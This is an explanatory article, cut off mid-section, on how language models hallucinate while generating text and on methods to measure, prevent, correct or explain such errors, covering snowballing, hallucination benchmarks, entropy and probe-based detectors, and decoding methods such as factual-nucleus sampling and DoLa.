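# Preventing, correcting and explaining hallucinations while a language model is writing

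## How a model writes live, and where one can step in

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Some of their output sounds like plain fact but is false or goes beyond the documents the user supplied. Researchers call such output a hallucination. Critics object that the word suggests a mind misperceiving the world, but no replacement has caught on.

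Developers can try to reduce hallucinations before a model is used, by cleaning the training data or changing the training, or check an answer once it is complete. They can also step in while the model is writing, often as the reader watches, using three strategies. Prevention changes how the model chooses its next words. Correction repairs an error already in the text. Explanation shows the reader the reasoning, sources or uncertainty behind the text.

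### One token at a time

A model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Take a model that has so far written "The Eiffel Tower opened in". Those words, together with the user's question and any documents that came with it, form the prefix. From the prefix the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

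$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses.

Suppose that only three continuations matter, that each year is a single token, and that the logits are 3.0 for "1887", 2.6 for "1889" and 1.1 for "1890". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 55%, 37% and 8%. The tower opened in 1889, but construction began in 1887, so that year also appears near the tower's name in many texts. These invented logits show how an error can start when a wrong token has the highest probability and the right one is not far below it, though a current model is unlikely to get such a famous date wrong.

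Decoding is the procedure that picks one token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so here it would write "1887" every time. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, and would produce "1887" in a little over half of all runs. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens and raises the share of "1887" to 68%. Top-k sampling draws from only the k most probable tokens, while nucleus sampling draws from the smallest group whose probabilities reach a chosen total. None of these settings involves a check against facts, and in this case most of them favour the wrong year. The chosen token is then added to the prefix, and the model computes the probabilities for the next one.

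### False about the world, or unsupported by a source

For all three strategies, a hallucination is generated content that is stated as fact but is false about the world or unsupported by the source the model was given. In their survey of the field, *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) also count logical contradictions.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) contains examples of both kinds. When the researchers asked whether any senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale. Hale went to Bowdoin, so the answer is false about the world. In another task, the researchers gave GPT-4 a list of flights between cities with names such as "City K", stated that the list was complete, and asked for a route. GPT-4 proposed one that included a flight from City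 K to City G, which was not on the list. The cities exist only in the prompt, so the claim is wrong only because the source does not support it.

A checker therefore needs knowledge of the world to check the claim about Hale's college, but only the supplied text to check the one about the flight. A claim can also be unsupported without being false, as when a summary adds a true date that the original document never mentions. Citations can be partly accurate. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a claim that cited a real source, but part of the content attributed to that source was made up.

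### Why an early error is expensive

Chat products commonly stream their answers, showing each token as the model produces it. The reader may therefore read, believe or copy "1887" before any check has finished. An operator can avoid this by holding the answer back until it is complete and verified, but then the reader has to wait for the whole answer.

An error in the prefix can also make a second error likely, if the second is consistent with the first. After "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887", a natural continuation is "two years ahead of the World's Fair for which Eiffel's company built it". After "1889", that clause would make no sense, and its probability would be close to zero.

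Zhang and colleagues named this effect snowballing and designed an experiment to isolate it. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions: whether a given number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities in a list of twelve flights. Theoretical results suggest that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, cannot in general solve the prime and flight problems in the single step that produces one token. Yet the two models tested, ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and GPT-4, opened with "Yes" or "No" in more than 95% of cases and explained afterwards, with the answer already in the prefix.

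ChatGPT's verdicts were wrong on 60% of the questions and GPT-4's on 83%. These are not general error rates, because every question within a set had the same correct answer (all the numbers were prime, for instance), so a model biased toward the other answer would do worse than chance. The researchers chose questions with the same answer so that each wrong verdict would come with a specific false claim they could extract and test. GPT-4, for example, said 9,677 was not prime and justified this by factoring it as 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685.

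They then asked the same model about the false claim alone, in a new session. GPT-4, for example, said that 13 does not divide 9,677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false justifications and GPT-4 rejected 87%, with rates ranging from 37% for ChatGPT's false factorisations to 97% for its invented flights. The study did not measure how often the models would have rejected a true justification. Even so, missing knowledge does not easily explain why a model makes a claim that it then rejects. Zhang and colleagues think training is the likely cause, because a model is trained to continue text that people wrote but in use continues its own text, including its errors. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gives a compatible account, in which a false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the prefix strengthens the statistical association with further wrong output.

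Changing the temperature hardly helped. At 0.9, GPT-4 still got 82% of the questions wrong. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut the error rates to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4, because the models then wrote their working before their answer. But of the 58 errors that GPT-4 still made, 55 rested on a false step in its working that it rejected when asked about it separately.

Another possible remedy was beam search, a decoding method that carries several candidate texts forward at once and can drop one that began badly. The researchers could not try it because OpenAI's interface did not offer it. It also fits poorly with streaming, because the software would have to show the reader one opening while it was still considering others.

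The percentages come from 2023 tests of two models on questions designed to provoke the failure. Many current models write a reasoning trace, a stretch of intermediate text, before they answer, so they no longer open with a blind "Yes" or "No". But they still generate text in the same loop, and a false statement in the prefix still influences whatever follows.

### How often current models err

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, runs a benchmark for the kind of fact in the Eiffel Tower sentence. The questions in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) are hard and call for a short, exact answer such as a date, a name or a number. The model gets no documents or search tool, and the prompt instructs it to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

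Two figures come out of this. With $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct and $i$ incorrect answers, and $a$ abstentions (questions the model declined to answer), they are:

$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score runs from −100, when every answer is wrong, to +100, when every answer is right. Zero can mean as many wrong answers as right ones, or a model that declined every question. Subtracting wrong answers removes the reward for guessing that a plain accuracy score gives. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of all answers are false.

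The autumn 2026 version has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Carbon with 11%. Carbon therefore led on net score but not on hallucination rate, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) presented it as the model least likely to hallucinate.

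From these published figures one can work out roughly what two of the models did with 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59 | about 5 | about 37 | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | about 22 | about 10 | 46 | about 69% |

The "about" figures were calculated from rounded scores, so a row may not add up to exactly 100. Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. For someone reading along live, the difference in wrong answers matters more than the eight-point gap in net scores. Of the answers that were plainly right or plainly wrong, about one in four was wrong for Fable 5.1 and about one in fourteen for Carbon.

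Models have improved a good deal since the benchmark first appeared in November 2025, when the best net score was 4.8 and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing the two versions directly, because the newer one drops questions that had become too easy and adds others. But most models score lower on the new set, so the change of questions cannot explain the rise.

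It is less clear how far the numbers apply to everyday use, because the benchmark selects for difficulty and turns off search. Errors are rarer on easy questions but still occur. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports a top score of 92.4% on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. Models also hallucinate in longer conversations with search turned on. The Decoder reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, did so in about 30% of cases. Long answers also create more chances for error because they contain many claims.

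### Three ways to handle a wrong date

Return to the model that has written "The Eiffel Tower opened in" and is about to add "1887".

Prevention acts after the model has computed the logits but before the next token is drawn. At that point, the software can still lower the score of "1887", raise that of "1889", steer the sentence towards something safer such as "the late 1880s", or make the model abstain from giving a date. If this works, the reader sees a correct or more cautious sentence and doesn't learn that anything was in doubt. Lamba and colleagues use "prevention" for better training data and better training, whereas prevention during writing changes only the decoding and leaves the trained model as it is.

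Correction happens after the model has written "1887". A separate checker or the model itself finds the error, and the system either replaces the year with "1889" or adds a sentence that corrects it. A retraction is a weaker form of correction that withdraws the date without offering another. Speed matters because of snowballing, in which the model builds later text on an earlier error. If the model has already written the clause about the World's Fair, changing only the year leaves a sentence in which the tower opened in 1889, two years before a fair held in 1889.

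Explanation can leave the wrong date in the text and add a link to a page on the tower's history, a mark that signals low confidence, or a reasoning trace showing that the year came from the start of construction. The sentence stays wrong, so readers may still be misled unless they use the added information.

Advocates of prevention want no false text to reach the reader, because readers can't unread it. Advocates of correction accept that errors will appear, but want them fixed before the reader relies on them or the model builds on them. Advocates of explanation want readers to see what supports a claim so they can decide how far to trust it.

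## How the risk of a hallucination is measured during writing

A system needs some sign of where an error is before it can prevent it, correct it or warn the reader. There is no time for a person to check each sentence during writing, so the system relies on a risk signal, a number that estimates how likely the current text is to be a hallucination. Some signals come from probabilities that the model already computes. Others require generating extra answers to the same question or reading the activations, the numbers that the network computes for each token before it produces the logits.

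Suppose a system flags everything with a score above some threshold. Recall is the share of real hallucinations that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct items that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUC (area under the curve) covers all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every hallucination scores higher than every correct item.

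### Entropy and perplexity

The cheapest signal is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

In the invented Eiffel Tower example, the model gave 55% to "1887", 37% to "1889" and 8% to "1890". The three terms are 0.33, 0.37 and 0.20, so the entropy is 0.90. The maximum for three options is 1.10, when all are equally likely. If the model had given 97% to one year, 2% to another and 1% to the last, the entropy would be only 0.15.

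Perplexity depends only on the probability of the chosen token. For a single token, it is one divided by that probability, so it would be about 1.8 if the model wrote "1887" and about 12 if it wrote "1890". The entropy is 0.90 in both cases because it is calculated from the probabilities of all the possible tokens before one is chosen.

Neither number requires extra computation, but both also change with harmless choices of wording. After "The Eiffel Tower", a model may give similar probabilities to "opened", "was" and "first", so the entropy is high even if all three sentences would give the same date, 1889. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes this as mixing uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing.

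### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Their method samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups.

A second language model groups the answers by judging whether they follow from each other. "It opened in 1889" and "The opening was in 1889" follow from each other, so they share a group. "It opened in the 1880s" follows from both, but neither follows from it, so it goes in a separate group.

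Say the model answers ten times and words every answer differently. Five answers mean 1887, four mean 1889 and one means 1890. In the simple version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, the probability of a meaning is its share of the answers:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.94$$

Treating every wording as a separate answer would give an entropy of 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. If all ten named the right year, this method would still give 2.30, whereas semantic entropy would be zero. Another version of semantic entropy adds up the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in each group. But *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) warns that these probabilities can be very sensitive to small changes in the model, which makes the result less reliable.

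The method also takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that it needs several full answers, and that the number of comparisons between them grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs. The paper's statistical method reaches the same accuracy with 41% fewer answers on average, but that is still a lot of extra text for each claim in a long live answer.

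### How a model can be confident and wrong

If all ten answers had been 1887, the semantic entropy would also have been zero. It measures how much the answers agree, and a model can give the same false answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore aim to detect only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that another attempt would probably produce a different one. A false date that the model learned from its training text isn't arbitrary in this sense.

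An error can also start out uncertain and become confident a word later, as when "1887" makes the false clause about the World's Fair probable. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this by comparing the model doing the writing with a stronger model that received the same prefix. For each candidate token $x$, the disagreement between them is $\delta(x) = \ln p_M(x) - \ln p_O(x)$, where $p_M$ is the writing model's probability and $p_O$ the stronger model's. The average squared disagreement, weighted by the writing model's probabilities, splits into two parts:

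$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \big(H(p_M,p_O) - H(p_M)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

$H(p_M)$ is the writing model's entropy. $H(p_M,p_O)$ measures how improbable the writing model's likely tokens are under the stronger model, and $\mathrm{Var}[\delta]$ measures how much the disagreement between the two models varies across candidates. The writing model's entropy is therefore only one input to the first part and is not used in the second.

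In tests on the open Qwen3 models, both entropy and disagreement jumped at the start of an unsupported claim. Entropy then halved within one token, while disagreement took three to five. Semantic entropy also weakened after the first error. It was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another than on the first in a run, although the later claims were nearly four times as numerous (10,900 against 2,858). These results come from a single-author preprint, and the semantic entropy test covered models of at most 8 billion parameters. They fit the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues found, and they suggest that a system relying on entropy is most likely to catch an error at the first wrong token.

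### Why activations carry a signal

Chakrabarti's argument applies to signals computed from output probabilities. A probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, has access to more information, because some of the information in the activations is lost when the network computes those probabilities. But a probe could detect hallucinations only if the activations differ when a model lacks the relevant facts.

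Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found that activations in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 differ between names the model knows and names it doesn't. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. Some patterns appeared almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types of entity. One pattern for unknown names was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown" but not on LeBron James, and on the invented film "20 Angry Men" but not on "12 Angry Men".

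To test whether the patterns affect what the model writes, the researchers strengthened them artificially. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the smallest Gemma 2 model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse to answer about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" pattern made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The researchers also strengthened random patterns as a control. The patterns work partly through attention, the process by which a transformer moves information between tokens. The "unknown" pattern reduced attention to the name in the parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about the entity. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

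*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces a related circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The circuit is made of features, which are patterns of activations that researchers can match to concepts. The evidence suggests that in a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Features for known entities suppress this group. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the "can't answer" features were suppressed and the model answered basketball. The name Michael Batkin didn't suppress them, so the model said it had no record of him. When the researchers activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

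The same circuit can also fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-entity features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group although the model had no suitable paper to name. Strongly suppressing the known-entity features eventually led the model to refuse.

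Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they had to change features far beyond their normal strength to get clear effects. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan. Still, both studies found that activations reflect whether a name is familiar and that this affects whether the model answers. However, a name can be familiar to the model even when the model lacks the fact needed to answer the question.

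### Scoring names and dates as they appear

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) describes a probe for long answers, which mix true and false details. The probe scores entities, such as names, dates and citations, rather than whole claims. An entity such as "1887" has a clear beginning and end, so the probe can score it as soon as it appears. A claim may be complete only at the end of a sentence, and checkers usually reword claims before looking them up, so the result no longer lines up with particular tokens. The researchers also argue that false claims typically contain a made-up or misused entity.

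Training such a probe requires many examples of right and wrong entities. The researchers used the 2,280 prompts in the existing LongFact set and wrote about ten times as many new ones, which ask about specialist topics, famous people, citations and court cases. Several models answered them at length. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then picked out the entities and marked each as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated.

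The labels contain many errors. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with the labelling model on 84% of them. In a stricter test, the researchers rewrote Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 false details. The labelling model found 729 (80.6%) of these and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the details the researchers had not changed.

The probe itself is very simple:

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

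Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the list of activations for token $i$, taken from a layer about 95% of the way through the network. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight from $\mathbf{w}$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and uses the function $\sigma$ to turn the sum into a probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens.

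The labels cover whole phrases, but often only one token in a phrase is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may lie only in the final "02". If training demanded a high score for every token, it would penalise the probe for giving "born" a low one. The researchers therefore combined two kinds of penalty, or loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i,p_i) + \omega\sum_s \mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\big)$$

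BCE (binary cross-entropy) equals $-\ln p$ for an item labelled as hallucinated and $-\ln(1-p)$ for any other, so confident mistakes are penalized most. The first sum runs over all tokens, each with a label $y_i$ and a weight $a_i$, which is ten times higher for tokens inside entities. The second runs over the labelled phrases $s$ and uses only the highest-scoring token in each. If the four tokens of a wrong "born in 2002" score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, this second penalty is 0.11. If the date is right, the same scores give a penalty of 2.30, because a single high score would cause a false alarm. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later mainly from the highest-scoring token in each phrase.

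A second version of the probe also trains adapters, small additions to the network's weights that make its activations more informative. The table gives results for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on long answers from LongFact and short answers to trivia questions. Recall is measured at a threshold that gives a 10% false alarm rate.

| Signal | AUC, long answers | Recall, long answers | AUC, trivia | Recall, trivia |
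|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.81 | 50% |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 | 55% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 | 86% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 | 95% |

The probes outperform the other signals by an especially wide margin on long answers, where semantic entropy has no higher an AUC than plain token entropy even though it takes more computation. On medical questions from a dataset left out of training, the probe with adapters reached an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy. On short answers, signals that take little computation can be competitive with the probes. On trivia questions put to the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, for example, token entropy reached 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92.

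Suppose an answer contains 100 names and dates, of which 10 are hallucinated. With a recall of about 70% and 10% false alarms, the probe would flag about seven of the hallucinated ones and about nine of the 90 correct ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. The researchers consider this performance insufficient for high-stakes use. The faulty labels also make the exact figures uncertain, because some apparent false alarms may be real errors that the labelling model missed.

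Another drawback of adapters is that they change the model's activations and therefore its text, which a linear probe does not do. Obeso and colleagues limited this change by penalizing any shift in the output probabilities. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC stayed at 0.89, and a judge model preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's 52.8% of the time, so quality did not seem to suffer.

Probes trained on one model also worked on text written by other models, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC. A probe may therefore partly detect features that made-up details share regardless of which model wrote them, rather than only gaps in the writing model's own knowledge. Probes trained on short answers carried over less well to long text, scoring about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long text.

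### What monitoring costs in a live system

A probe reuses activations that the model already computes, so it should add little delay. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) measured this delay in a working system. SingProbe, which has versions for 29 open models, reads activations from three layers. At every token, it updates one score for hallucination and others for unsafe requests and answers. On Ling-3.0-flash, with 1 to 32 requests running at once, the probe increased the time between tokens by 0.18% to 0.45%, which is less than 0.1 milliseconds if tokens normally arrive every 20 milliseconds.

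SingProbe also avoids the expensive labelling of individual entities. It is trained on whole answers labelled as hallucinated or not, and training gives more weight to tokens that already have high scores. But the reported hallucination results are also for whole answers, so they don't show how precisely the probe can locate a wrong name or date.

The team first ran the detector on six collections of answers that Ling-3.0-flash read but did not write. The average AUC was 0.80, ranging from 0.60 to 0.97 across the collections. The model then wrote its own answers to seven other sets of questions, and a larger model compared these with reference answers. The average AUC was 0.73. The AUC was 0.86 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and 0.74 on AA-Omniscience, but only 0.49, no better than guessing, on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

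The two tests used different questions, so the drop from 0.80 to 0.73 doesn't show that live text is harder to monitor. But another detector, DRIFT, matched SingProbe on the existing answers and fell to 0.65 in the live test. A good result on fixed text is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on live text. The score can also trigger a change in the writing, as in the medical version, SingProbe-Med, or in systems that stop when a probe flags the text. Developers can use probe scores as rewards in training.

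### Before the first token

Some of the risk can be measured before the model writes anything. Ferrando and colleagues found a pattern in an older Gemma model's activations, taken from before the answer, that separated questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong with an AUC of 0.73. A system could use such a signal to decline the question, search for documents or pass the question to a stronger model.

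Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, improved on the usual training method by sampling ten answers to each question and training the probe to predict the share that was wrong. If four of the ten are wrong, the target is 0.4, even if the model's single most likely answer is right. Earlier probes learned from one answer per question, marked right or wrong, although a model may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

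They also let the probe learn which words of the question matter most. Each token's activations $\mathbf{h}_j$ get a weight

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\mathbf{q}^\top \mathbf{h}_j}}{\sum_k e^{\mathbf{q}^\top \mathbf{h}_k}}$$

where $\mathbf{q}$ is a list of numbers learned in training. The probe adds up the weighted activations and scores the total, while a simpler probe would average all tokens equally. In "When did the Eiffel Tower open?", the name could then count for more than "did".

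All five models tested have at most about 9 billion parameters. The table compares this probe's results with the best result from any detector that could also use the finished answer. Each range runs from the worst model to the best.

| Questions | AUC before writing | Best AUC after writing |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.69–0.86 | 0.80–0.88 |
| Natural Questions (real search queries) | 0.66–0.82 | 0.68–0.77 |
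| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 0.59–0.75 | 0.68–0.75 |

For short factual answers, the question already contains much of the signal that predicts a hallucination. The early probe falls further behind on HotpotQA, where more depends on how the model works out its answer. Although the models' activations contained a usable signal, asking the models to rate their confidence in advance was far less useful, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.61.

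An early score can't show where in an answer the error will be. To find the few wrong details in a long, mostly correct biography, the system would still need a signal that updates as the model writes. The tests also don't show how well the method works on much larger models.

### Errors that these signals miss

Many false statements contain no made-up entity. Karpathy and the ImageNet paper are both real, for example, and only the link between them is false. Likewise, 1887 is a real year in the history of the Eiffel Tower. Obeso and colleagues name such statements as the main limit of scoring entities. Their labelling model sometimes avoided the problem by marking a longer phrase as false. Their probe also did well on mathematics problems, with an AUC of about 0.87, so it evidently detects more than invented names. But a signal based on familiarity is least likely to help with false statements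 whose parts are all familiar.

Statements that a supplied document does not support, like GPT-4's invented flight, pose a different problem because Obeso and colleagues did not design their probe to compare text with a source. SingProbe's training covers unsupported answers more broadly, but its AUC was still only 0.73 on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on retrieved documents.

False facts that a model has learned may be the hardest errors to detect. If many pages in the training data wrongly gave 1887 as the tower's opening year, the model could give that year a high probability and repeat it in all ten sampled answers. Entropy and semantic entropy would both be low, and the tower's name would still activate the features for a known entity. A probe trained on labels from web searches might catch some of these errors if their activations differ from those of true facts, but the work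 on known entities gives no reason to expect such a difference. If the web still repeats the mistake, the labelling model may also mark 1887 as supported, and the probe would then learn to give it a low risk score.

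## Prevention by changing which words can be chosen

If the model never writes an error, nobody is misled and nothing needs correcting. A correction can arrive after the reader has copied the wrong date, and a warning helps only readers who notice it and take it seriously. Prevention doesn't depend on the reader, and it also keeps the error out of the prefix. If the model never writes "1887", it has no wrong date from which to derive the false clause about the World's Fair.

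A second argument for prevention is that the model often already has the information it needs to answer correctly. In the Eiffel Tower example, "1889" already has a probability of 37%, so a small change in the probabilities would be enough to correct the answer. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) looked for this kind of unused knowledge in Meta's LLaMA-7B, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Probes told true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's own answers. This gap overstates what better decoding could recover, because random guessing would make a probe right half the time but would usually produce a wrong answer to an open question. But GPT-4 also rejected most of its own false claims in a new session, so at least some errors seem to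 come from how a model picks its words rather than from missing knowledge.

The best-known methods date from 2022 and 2023. They act at every token, whether or not anything is about to go wrong.

### Narrowing the draw as a sentence goes on

Nucleus sampling, which draws only from the likeliest tokens up to a total probability $p$, makes text more varied but also lets in less likely names and dates. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, argued that the randomness does more harm late in a sentence than at its start. Almost any opening can still lead to a true sentence. After "Samuel Witwer's father is", few continuations are true, and their model wrote "a Lutheran minister", which it had made up. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, shrinks the total as the sentence goes on:

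$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{t-1}\}$$

Here $t$ is the token's position in the sentence, $\lambda$ sets how fast the total shrinks, and $\omega$ is its minimum. With $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$, the total is 0.9 for the first token and 0.59 for the fifth, and it reaches the minimum at the twelfth. After a full stop, it returns to 0.9.

The researchers tested this on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, which continued short factual prompts. They counted how many of the named entities in the new text did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. They also measured diversity, as the number of different four-token sequences across ten continuations relative to their length, and repetition, as how often a text ends by repeating itself.

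| Decoding | Entities not in the article | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Nucleus, $p = 0.9$ | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |

Factual-nucleus sampling comes close to the accuracy of greedy decoding with far less repetition. It also made fewer errors than using a lower $p$ for the whole text at the same level of diversity. But 42% is still a high error rate, even though the count includes true details that the article leaves out. *REAL Sampling* (2024) points out that the code for this benchmark checks only the first sentence after the prompt, while hallucinations become more likely as a text gets longer. The results are therefore weak evidence about long answers.

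Factual-nucleus sampling prevents errors that come from an unlucky draw, but it can also make errors more frequent when the model's most likely token is wrong. If each word of "The Eiffel Tower opened in" is one token, the year comes sixth, and by then the total has fallen to 0.53. "1887" has a probability of 55%, which is enough to reach the total alone, so the model writes it every time. Ordinary nucleus sampling with a total of 0.9 would also allow the correct "1889" and pick it in 40% of runs.

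### Comparing late layers with early ones

When a model ranks a wrong token first, a method has to change the ranking to correct it. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) tried to do this in *DoLa* with information from inside the network. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last one produces logits. Applying the same final calculation to the activations of an earlier layer shows what the model would have predicted at that point. In LLaMA-7B, the predictions for words such as "was" and "the" settled by the middle layers, but those for names and dates, such as the year of Wole Soyinka's Nobel Prize, kept changing until the last few layers. The researchers concluded that the later layers were adding factual knowledge.

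DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", therefore scores each token by how much its probability grew:

$$F(x) = \ln\frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}$$

The last layer gives the probability $q_N$, and an earlier layer gives $q_M$. For each new token, the software picks the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the last layer's. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

In an example with invented numbers, a model is asked for the capital of Washington State. The last layer gives Seattle 50% and Olympia 40%, while the earlier layer gave them 48% and 5%. DoLa scores Seattle 0.04 and Olympia 2.08, so the model writes Olympia, the right answer, even though Seattle has the higher final probability. DoLa excludes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability. Without that rule, a nonsense token whose probability rose from one in a million to one in a thousand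 would score 6.9 and be chosen.

In its first tests, DoLa raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA by 12 to 17 points across four sizes of LLaMA, and decoding took only 1% to 8% longer. When asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, LLaMA-33B gave July 4, 1776, but with DoLa it gave the correct date, August 2. DoLa could also introduce errors. The plain model declined to comment on the effects of red shoes, but with DoLa it answered that they make it harder to hide.

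The gains did not carry over to most other models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. They first found that Chuang and colleagues had scored multiple-choice questions by adding up the raw scores $F$ as if they were log-probabilities, which can favour an answer because of its length. With this corrected, DoLa raised LLaMA-7B from 0.41 to 0.52 on one TruthfulQA measure, compared with the 0.64 originally reported. Among newer models, Llama 3 scored the same with and without DoLa at both sizes tested, and the largest Qwen 2 model fell from 0.63 to 0.46. Apart from the original LLaMA, only Pythia improved clearly, and it got three points worse on a second benchmark.

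Da Silva and colleagues also looked for the reason by following the probabilities of right and wrong answers from layer to layer. Both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer. If Seattle and Olympia had each stood at 1% in the earlier layer, their scores would be 3.9 and 3.7, and Seattle would still rank first. The contrast changes the order only if the wrong answer was already likely before the right one became likely.

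On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *PruneCD* (2025) found that DoLa almost always picked the lowest layer it was allowed to consider, whatever the token. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tried 24 settings of layer contrast on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers, and none produced a meaningful net gain. One setting for Mistral-7B, for example, fixed 22 of the errors but spoiled 16 of the correct answers. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention to choose the layer instead. Even with a better choice of layer, DoLa can't correct misinformation from the training data because it uses only what the model has learned, as Chuang and colleagues acknowledged from the start.

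### Giving the source more weight

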